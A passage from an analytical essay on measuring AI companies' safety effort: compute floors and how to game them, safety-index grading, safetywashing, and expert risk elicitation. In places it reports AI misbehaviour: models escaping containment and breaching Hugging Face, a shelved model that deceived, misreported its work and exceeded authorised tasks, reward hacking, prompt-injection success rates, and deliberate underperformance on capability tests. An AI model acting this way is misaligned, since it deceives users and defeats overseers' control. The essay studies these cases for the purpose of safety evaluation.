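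The phrase "to date" also fixed the denominator at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year after that, the promised 20 units out of 100 would have been 1.25% of its total after four years. The South China Morning Post wrote that the pledge covered compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include chips it had not yet bought. A fifth of the total after four years of doubling would be 320 units, 16 times as much. The reported 1–2% is also ambiguous, because it could be a share of the 2023 stock or of OpenAI's total at the time of measurement.

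OpenAI could have avoided most of this by publishing a quarterly minimum, in chip-hours, for teams it named in advance. An outsider would still have needed access to the company's records to check whether it met the minimum.

### Enforcement by publication

A regulator who enforces a safety floor would normally have to decide which research counts as safety, and companies know far more than the regulator about their projects that mix safety with other work. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this decision by requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the reserved compute.

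By default, a company would publish the results of every job and the code behind it. It could withhold code that reveals the design of its models under exceptions agreed in advance, and researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability progress was published. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

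The rule gives a company an incentive to use the reserved compute for work it doesn't mind sharing. Suppose a capability experiment costs $10 million and would give the company a $30 million advantage over its rivals if the result stayed secret. If the company runs it on the reserved compute, it still pays the $10 million, but its rivals can read the result and most of the advantage disappears. It would do better to run that experiment on its other compute.

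Publication may not deter companies completely. The think tank IFP points out that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and that Google published detailed research in 2022 on how performance improves with compute and data. Rivals could use both companies' capability research. The AI Futures Project itself assumes that safety research on 25% of a company's compute would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. Its plan leaves only 5% for capability research, so this spillover would double the effective amount.

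The rule could also make the research less relevant. A company that has to publish its experiments may keep its newest code and methods out of them. Its researchers might then test a way of detecting deception on an older model and learn little about whether it works on the model that customers use. Looser publication rules would reduce this problem, but they would also make it easier to hide capability work. Some safety research is also dangerous to publish in full, such as a study of how to bypass the safeguards that stop a model from helping to make a virus.

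The group considers another version about as good as its own. Companies would keep their safety research private, and auditors would check its purpose and estimate how much each company could gain from any capability insights in it. The government would adjust the floor to reflect those gains. Researchers could then work on the newest models, but auditors would again have to judge what counts as safety.

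### Three ways to meet a floor without more safety

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of an indicator to stop measuring what it used to once people make it a target. A safety share is especially vulnerable because a company can change the numerator, the denominator or the quality of the work.

Suppose the company with 1,000 units of compute has to meet a 25% floor. It currently reports 5%.

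| Response to the floor | Capability research | Useful safety research | Reported safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 50 | 5% |
| Moves 200 units to useful safety research | 150 | 250 | 25% |
| Relabels 200 units of capability research | 350 | 50 | 25% |
| Moves 800 units outside the count | 350 | 50 | 25% |
| Moves 200 units to safety research of little use | 150 | 50 | 25% |

The company could relabel work without lying. It might have 200 units of work on making its models follow instructions, which it used to call product development and now calls alignment. A floor on the safety share would give Anthropic a reason to stop counting its mixed work as capability research. Anthropic says it expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on slowing down. Readers would then have to work out how much of any rise in the safety share came from relabelling rather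 than new research.

The company could shrink the denominator by moving customer service (600 units) to a subsidiary that the rule doesn't cover and having a partner run 200 units of its capability research. The count would then cover only 200 units, including the same 50 units of safety research. The AI Futures Project anticipates that a company could get around its 70% floor for customers in a similar way, by having an outside firm generate training data and send it back. It would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers.

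Work of little use is the hardest to prohibit. The company could run the same test thousands of times on an old model, and an auditor would find that every chip-hour went to safety. Publishing the work would at least let other researchers see that it was poor, and donating the compute to a nonprofit would give it to people with more reason to use it well. But even useless safety research reduces the compute left for capabilities, from 350 units to 150 in the example, so the floor partly works for someone who mainly wants AI development to slow down.

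Whether a company meets a threshold can also depend on whether monitoring its AI systems counts as safety effort. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a figure that resembles the 2023 pledge but covers monitoring rather than research. If that overhead applied to all of a company's other compute, monitoring would use 20 of every 120 units, or about 17% of the total. The monitoring may prevent serious harm, and it is safety effort in the ordinary sense. But a company that counted it could pass a 15% floor without doing any safety research.

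### The same share at different levels of risk

Even if every company reported honestly, a fixed share would be right only by accident. If $K$ is a company's total compute, the share it needs to reach the required effort $E^{*}$ is

$$s^{*} = \frac{E^{*}}{K}$$

$E^{*}$ depends on the baseline risk, so $s^{*}$ does too. Suppose every 100 units of safety research halve the risk, the company has 1,000 units, and the highest tolerated risk is 1%. A 25% floor assigns 250 units to safety research, which cuts the risk by a factor of 5.7 whatever the baseline.

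| Baseline risk | Share needed to reach 1% | Risk left under a 25% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 0.09% |
| 4% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 53% | 7.1% |

At a baseline risk of 0.5%, the floor takes a quarter of the company's compute even though the risk was already within the limit. At 40%, the company can comply fully and still be seven times over the limit. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar pattern using a much more detailed model, which also considers whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. With the same limit on what customers lose, extra safety compute reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. These figures depend on assumed risks and are not forecasts, but a government that would accept a 20% chance of catastrophe would find the programme sufficient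 only in the second scenario.

The AI Futures Project makes a related criticism of its own proposal, which holds capability research to a constant share of compute. Most of the extra time this gains comes while AI systems are still relatively weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A constant share also gives a company no reason to withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving, or to choose a safer design that costs more to run.

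### The case for a crude rule

The best defence of a flat minimum share is that a crude rule governments can enforce may achieve more than an exact one they can't. Suppose a rule sets the share a company must spend on safety according to its risk. An accurate assessor would require 53% from the company with a baseline risk of 40%. If the company persuades the assessor that its baseline risk is only 4%, it has to spend just 20%, and a flat minimum of 25% would have produced more safety research. The AI Futures Project adds that a compute rule is harder for a government to misuse than a risk assessment, because it applies equally to all leading companies. Bribery would also be easier to catch, because a compute log is harder to dispute than an assessor's judgement.

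Gan offers some support for committing early. In his model, a regulator who fixes constant shares before knowing how well safety research works loses little compared with one who knows in advance, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. That exception matters because the AI Futures Project expects safety work to have this effect. Gan also compares constant shares only with each other, so his result doesn't show that constant shares do as well as a rule that responds to risk.

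The reply depends on the floor being enforceable, and at 5% that is doubtful. The error Dean and Larsen expect in a compute audit could be larger than the whole floor. The AI Futures Project can tolerate this at the start because it treats the low floor as a trial, and it recommends a pilot at roughly 5–20% to work out the details of publication. A 25% floor would leave more room for error but cost a company much more, and someone who thinks the baseline risk is 0.5% would reasonably object to the expense.

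One compromise makes the share depend on conditions. IFP proposes that government and industry agree in advance on thresholds of unacceptable risk. Compute and staff would shift towards safety research, defences against misuse and wider use of existing AI only after a company crossed one. IFP doesn't think current conditions justify such a shift. Sceptics would give up little under this plan, but someone would still have to estimate the risk. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute but opposes requiring this by law, so a company could withhold the figures needed to check whether it had shifted any resources.

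ptd would tie the share to capability instead, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one score. Companies would commit to 25% by the time their models reach 205 points, with higher shares after that. The post puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at 169. A capability score is easier to check than a probability of catastrophe, but it would give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to be able to detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

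## Grading safety practices and test results

A company can use a quarter of its compute for safety research and learn nothing useful from it, so some evaluators look at what the effort produces. They grade the company's practices, such as whether outsiders test its models before release, or they test how the models behave.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades practices at nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

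### How a company gets its grade

Institute staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains closest to their field. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, and so on down to 0 for an F, with 0.3 more for a plus and 0.3 less for a minus. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

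| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
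| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute appears to round scores down to a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C because a C+ starts at 2.3, although one passage of the full report gives it a C+. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+, so a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade to a C.

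OpenAI's score fell so little that the change may have nothing to do with the company. Between the two editions, the panel gained a member and the current harms domain gained two indicators. If three experts grade a domain and the institute replaces one who gave a D with one who gives a B, the company's overall score rises by 0.11, nearly four times the size of OpenAI's fall. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is harder to explain this way, though xAI had also stopped answering the survey. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far they agreed, since four Cs produce the same average as two Bs and two Ds.

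### What an A in existential safety would require

The four indicators in the existential safety domain cover a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its published safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Companies score lower in this domain than in any other in the index, with six failing and none above a D+.

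On the grading scale, an A requires a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards" and research plans for preventing loss of control. A B requires a strong strategy with technical methods that are likely to prevent catastrophe. A C is for basic preparation with few measurable safeguards, a D for vague or incomplete plans, and an F for having no credible strategy or for adding to the danger. The institute's staff found no public plan from any of the nine companies that put numerical bounds on the risk of control or alignment failing, so a literal reading of the scale ruled out an A for all of them.

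But the scale doesn't specify what numbers such a plan would need. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wants proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. That is 10,000 times stricter than the objective for core melts that the US nuclear regulator adopted in 1983. An expert who would accept the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month could give the same plan a much better grade than Russell would, even if they agreed completely about how well it would work.

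The institute also doesn't say which grade counts as adequate. It describes companies with a C+ as far from adequate, so the threshold must be higher than that. If it is a B, Anthropic is about 1.7 points short in existential safety. This gap is hard to interpret because moving from an F to a D counts the same in the average as moving from a B to an A. A company might make the first move by publishing a document, while the second might require solving a problem that nobody has solved.

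Two of the four indicators also measure effort rather than results. Institute staff counted technical safety publications since 2023 and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI. The experts found no explicit safety strategy at any of the three, and scored them above the rest only because of their research and support for outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI each rose from a D to a D+ between the winter and summer editions, even though reviewers criticised both for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

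### How weights decide a ranking

A composite score combines several measurements into one number, so somebody has to decide how much each counts. Suppose two companies have these scores out of 4:

| | Transparency | Current harms | Existential safety | Average, equal weights | Average, existential safety counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.25 |
| Company B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.50 |

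Company A ranks above Company B if the three domains count equally, but below it if existential safety counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. The order changes when the weight on existential safety passes 43%. More evidence about the companies would not settle which is better, because the disagreement is about how much each domain matters.

The institute gives each domain a sixth of the total, but equal weighting is still a choice that affects the result. Information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If all 37 indicators counted equally, existential safety would make up 11% of the total instead of 17%, and information sharing would make up 27%. Within a domain, the institute sets no weights, and each expert decides which indicators matter most. This lets experts use their judgement, but two experts can grade the same domain on different grounds.

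Weights affect the real ranking too. Someone interested only in catastrophic harm might leave out the current harms domain, which includes user privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content. If we average the letter grades in the other five domains, xAI gets 0.54, Alibaba Cloud 0.48 and Z.ai 0.34, so xAI moves from seventh place to fifth. The letters are rounded, so the exact scores might give a slightly different result. xAI got an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. That is a terrible record, but whether xAI could keep control of a very powerful system is a separate question.

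A weighted average also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would average 3.33, a B+. Anyone who thinks that losing control of AI could kill everyone will find this absurd. One alternative is to use the lowest grade as the overall grade. Six of the nine companies would then get an F overall because of their existential safety grade alone. The drawback is that a company that improved everything except its worst domain would get no credit.

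### What companies and sceptics object to

Mistral told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so customers can run the models themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is itself a risk.

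Openness can't fully explain Mistral's grades, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also publish weights, and both got a C- for current harms where Mistral got an F. The institute even lists open weights as a way to support outside researchers. Still, Mistral has identified a real disagreement about what safety means. A company that publishes its weights will look careless if safety depends mainly on what the company does to control its models, but openness is an advantage if safety depends on outsiders being able to inspect them.

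Axios adds that the institute has long pushed for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Some of the indicators build those views into the score. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists that statement among its own projects. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably oppose the ban and still test its models carefully, so these indicators weaken the index's construct validity as a measure of safety practice. But they are only two of 37, and some companies would still lack a credible control strategy if the two were removed.

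Secrecy is a bigger problem for these grades than bias. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe them. Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it has an internal strategy for existential risk but no public one. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A grade may therefore be too low or too high, depending on how well the company describes its practices.

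### Whether such scores predict outcomes

The natural test of a preparedness score is whether high scorers do better in a catastrophe. AI has no record of catastrophes to check against, but Covid-19 allowed something close to this test in public health. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. Like the AI index, it drew on public information and combined its results across six categories. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Covid-19 began to spread a few months later, and both countries suffered heavily.

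Early studies were very critical of the index. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues compared wealthy countries' scores with how they handled the first months of the pandemic, and titled their paper *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020). But these early comparisons were seriously flawed, because a well-prepared country tests more people and records more of its deaths. Suppose Covid-19 kills 1,000 people per million in each of two countries, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%. The first will report 900 deaths per million and the second 300, so the country with better surveillance will look three times worse. Rich countries also have older populations, and Covid-19 killed mainly old people.

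Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year, and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower Covid-19 mortality. But the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also adjusted for differences between countries and found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either infections or deaths per infection. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

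It is easier to score laboratories and emergency plans than to score whether people will follow the plans. The same is probably true of AI companies. An outsider can check whether a company has published a rule for stopping a dangerous project, but not whether its leaders would obey the rule if a rival were only a month behind. The institute concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture for this reason.

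An early incident shows how hard the AI version of the test would be. OpenAI scored highest in the institute's risk assessment domain, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. In July, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, two OpenAI models escaped containment, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident is weak evidence against the grade, because OpenAI builds some of the most capable agents and tests them for hacking, which gave it more opportunities for such an accident than Mistral had. A company that monitors its models poorly might also never notice one. Researchers would need to adjust incident counts for exposure and reporting, as with Covid deaths, before comparing them with the grades. Even then, a score that predicted small accidents might not predict an existential catastrophe.

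### Levels instead of an average

Another approach is to define what would be adequate in each area and not to average at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, did this in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 and published in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. His six dimensions are:

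- *Trustworthy command*: the people who control the project, legally and in practice, can be trusted with it.
- *Research closure*: the project can keep dangerous findings from spreading.
- *Strong operational security*: outsiders, including foreign intelligence agencies, can't steal the code.
- *Common good commitment*: the project is credibly committed to everyone's welfare.
- *Alignment mindset*: someone with real technical authority can invent new safety measures, and everyone expects the problem to be very hard.
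- *Requisite resources*: the project has enough people, compute and private insights to lead less cautious rivals by at least a year.

He describes several levels for each, from a token effort upwards. Security is a token effort if the project only stops strangers from wandering through the building. It is adequate if a major government would have considerable trouble stealing the code unnoticed, which to him means screened staff and a guarded server room cut off from the internet. There is no total score, so excellent security can't make up for untrustworthy leaders.

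These levels define "enough" much more clearly than a C+ does. But they are one man's judgement, based on his view that a single mistake with a powerful system could be fatal. Someone who expects AI to develop gradually, with time to correct errors, would have little reason to demand a server room cut off from the internet. The levels can also conflict with the institute's grades. Mistral's open weights would fail his test of research closure badly, but the test could also count against a company for publishing detailed safety research that helped others build more powerful systems.

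Under the last dimension, a project that was adequate last year stops being adequate if a less cautious company catches up, even if the project itself hasn't changed. No company can guarantee a lead over less cautious rivals by working harder on safety, and trying to get one could speed up the race. A checklist of practices avoids this problem only because it doesn't take the race into account.

### Safety tests that measure capability

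Testing models avoids some of the problems of grading documents, because a model either gives instructions for making a nerve agent or it doesn't. But a test labeled "safety" may mostly measure how capable the model is.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely language models' rankings on safety tests matched their ranking on general capability. They gave each of several dozen models a single capability score, based on its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the first principal component of those results, the weighted combination that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. It accounted for about three quarters of the variation. They then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and the ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they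 are unrelated.

Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability. A company could therefore have improved its results on both by building a larger model and presented this as progress on safety. On a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons, the correlation was nearly −0.9, because more capable models answered more of the dangerous questions correctly.

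The choice of formula could matter as much as the choice of subject. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation with capability of about 0.95, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of about 0.2. The Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so a more accurate model does well on it even if it is no better calibrated.

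A high correlation doesn't make a test useless. If larger models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, and someone who thinks the risk is small can take this as evidence that ordinary progress solves some safety problems. But the correlation does matter for measuring safety *effort*. For that, we want to know how much better a model does than others of similar capability. If $S$ is its safety score and $\hat{S}(C)$ is the score typical for its capability $C$, the useful quantity is

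$$r = S - \hat{S}(C)$$

A model that scores 80 where similar models score 70 has an $r$ of 10. A model that scores 85 where similar models score 90 has an $r$ of −5, even though its raw score is higher.

The models in the 2024 study are long out of date, and newer tests focus on how models behave when they carry out tasks on their own. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that covers 17 such tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results. The rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Attacks that hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against one of Nvidia's open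 models.

Capability can't easily explain all of this. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined measure that ptd proposed for triggering a compute commitment. Yet their reward hacking rates differ by a factor of five. This suggests the test measures something beyond general ability, though it used only 25 scenarios and a different set might narrow the difference. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for someone else to confirm OpenAI's first place.

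### A model that missed the bar

Test results matter most when a bad one can stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

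Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is complete. This improvement may be connected to the decline in its safety results. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but sometimes the obstacle is a limit that the user set on purpose. Jain described safety as involving a trade-off, and OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the decline. The case suggests that safety tests don't only track capability, because the newer model was more capable but did worse on them.

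OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that the company has some safety standard and will accept a commercial cost to enforce it. A sceptic about regulation can fairly point out that no law required it. The Free Press Journal calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

It is much weaker evidence that the bar is high enough. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the paper did not name the evaluations. If the rule is "no worse than the last model", then any level of safety the last model had counts as enough, and harm can grow even when every model passes. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in one task out of 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that is 1,000 incidents a day. If the next model has the same rate but people give it ten million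 tasks a day, there will be 10,000, and its greater abilities could make each one more serious.

The decision also concerned release to the public. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which implies a lower bar for models it keeps inside the company. A model that might escape human control is dangerous even before customers can use it. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and that OpenAI finished those tests only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

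OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which had a low rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests. That is encouraging, but reward hacking is a different fault from exceeding a user's authority. Repeated testing also makes a pass less informative. If a company tests five unsafe versions of a model, and each independently has a 20% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. The problem is worse if engineers adjust each version to do well on the same tests, because the results then become a poorer measure of safety, an example of Goodhart's law. Holding back a set of tests that the engineers never see would help.

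To measure the gap in a case like this, an outsider would need the model's failure rate and the highest rate OpenAI accepts. If the limit were one overstep per 1,000 tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra made four, OpenAI would have to cut the rate by three quarters. OpenAI would also have to explain why one in 1,000 is low enough, which depends on how likely an overstep is to lead to serious harm.

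## Turning expert judgements into numbers

Risk ceilings and cost-benefit models both need a probability of catastrophe. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so the probability has to come from people's judgement. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. An organiser defines the event, chooses the experts and asks for their estimates. The organiser then tests the experts' judgement on questions with known answers, combines their estimates and reports how far they disagree.

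### Defining the event

A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists three AI researchers' estimates of the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's figure means at least 1% a year and Williams's means 33%, though Williams's applies only if there is no regulation or slowdown. Irving's can't be converted to a yearly risk because he gave no period.

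The time period attached to an estimate can also change when the estimate is repeated. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", but the summary at the top of the article uses "this decade". If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years means only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

Questions put to experts need to define the harm as carefully as the period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study set a much lower bar for catastrophe than extinction, so these figures can't be compared directly with estimates of extinction risk, most of which are far lower. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030,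 Experts Warn*, more than a million deaths would count, and so would losses above $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, so the result doesn't mean the experts saw a 10% chance of a million deaths.

### Choosing whom to ask

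In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The table compares their median forecasts with those of other groups.

| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
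| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, no date | 5% |
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Same question | 10% |
| 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Audience of a public event at Harvard | Close to the researchers' question | 40–60% |

Definitions explain some of the differences, but the groups also selected themselves. People who think AI could end humanity are more likely to attend a summit about it, and people who think it is harmless may be more willing to build it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the source of the Harvard figure, says the gap between the event's audience and the AI researchers probably partly reflects who chose to attend.

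The two figures for published researchers come from a survey that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues to take the newest edition. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at such venues.

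Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the previous edition of the survey was biased towards alarm. One worry is that anxious researchers are more likely to reply. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered what would follow if they were three times as likely to reply. In that case, although 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, only about 20% of the people invited would do so. In the newest edition the share of respondents was 51%, which the same correction reduces to 26%, still a quarter of published researchers. A threefold difference would be a large bias, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that most of the groups they could compare had replied at similar rates.

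### How the question changes the answer

The 2023 survey gave different people different versions of the extinction question. Some estimated how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely and permanently disempowered, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event can't be more probable. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A third version limited the question to the next 100 years, and the median was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

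In the newest edition, the median for the first version doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling may not reflect a big change of mind, because people like round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them switch. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents answered 10% or more. If about 15 of those had said 5% instead, the overall median would have been lower than 10%.

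Questions about timing show an even larger effect. Respondents thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked a similar-sounding question, when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. An open question can give a different impression. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can consistently put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, but a newspaper could use either survey to describe what AI researchers think.

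### Words and coloured grids

Some organisations ask experts for words instead of numbers, which hides disagreement. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in a 1964 essay that someone at the State Department asked him what this meant. Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the State Department official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

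Even when the words are defined in advance, many readers misunderstand them. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, many people who read sentences from the panel's reports took the phrase to mean a much lower probability, even with the definitions available. Printing the range next to the phrase brought their interpretations closer to what the panel meant.

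A *risk matrix* has a similar weakness. It is a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other, and the colour of each cell shows the priority of the risks in it. For example, a company might call a likelihood "high" above 10% and a severity "high" above 1,000 deaths.

| | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 11% | 1,100 | 121 | High likelihood, high severity: red |
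| Risk B | 9% | 1,000,000 | 90,000 | Low likelihood, high severity: yellow |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B is more than 700 times as large. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed in 2008 that such reversals are a general problem with risk matrices. A matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when the worst harms are also the rarest, as they often are. Catastrophic AI risks tend to fit this pattern. A company that has already estimated a risk's probability and severity can multiply the two numbers instead of using a matrix.

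### Testing the experts

When experts disagree, it makes sense to give more weight to those with better judgement. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method for this called the Classical Model. The organiser first asks *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which, from lowest to highest, should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

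With $q$ seed questions, let $s_i$ be the share of true answers that fell in bin $i$ and $p_i$ the share that should have. The expert's calibration score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2q\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a random quantity with a chi-squared distribution. The score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by this much through bad luck. Suppose that on ten questions, one expert's true answers fall five and five in the two middle bins. Her score is 0.55. Another expert gives very narrow ranges, and the truth falls outside them six times out of ten, three times on each side. His score is 0.002.

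Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which rewards narrow ranges. Without it, an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. If the overconfident expert is three times as informative, the first expert's answers still count about 100 times as much. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that the organiser can also give no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score.

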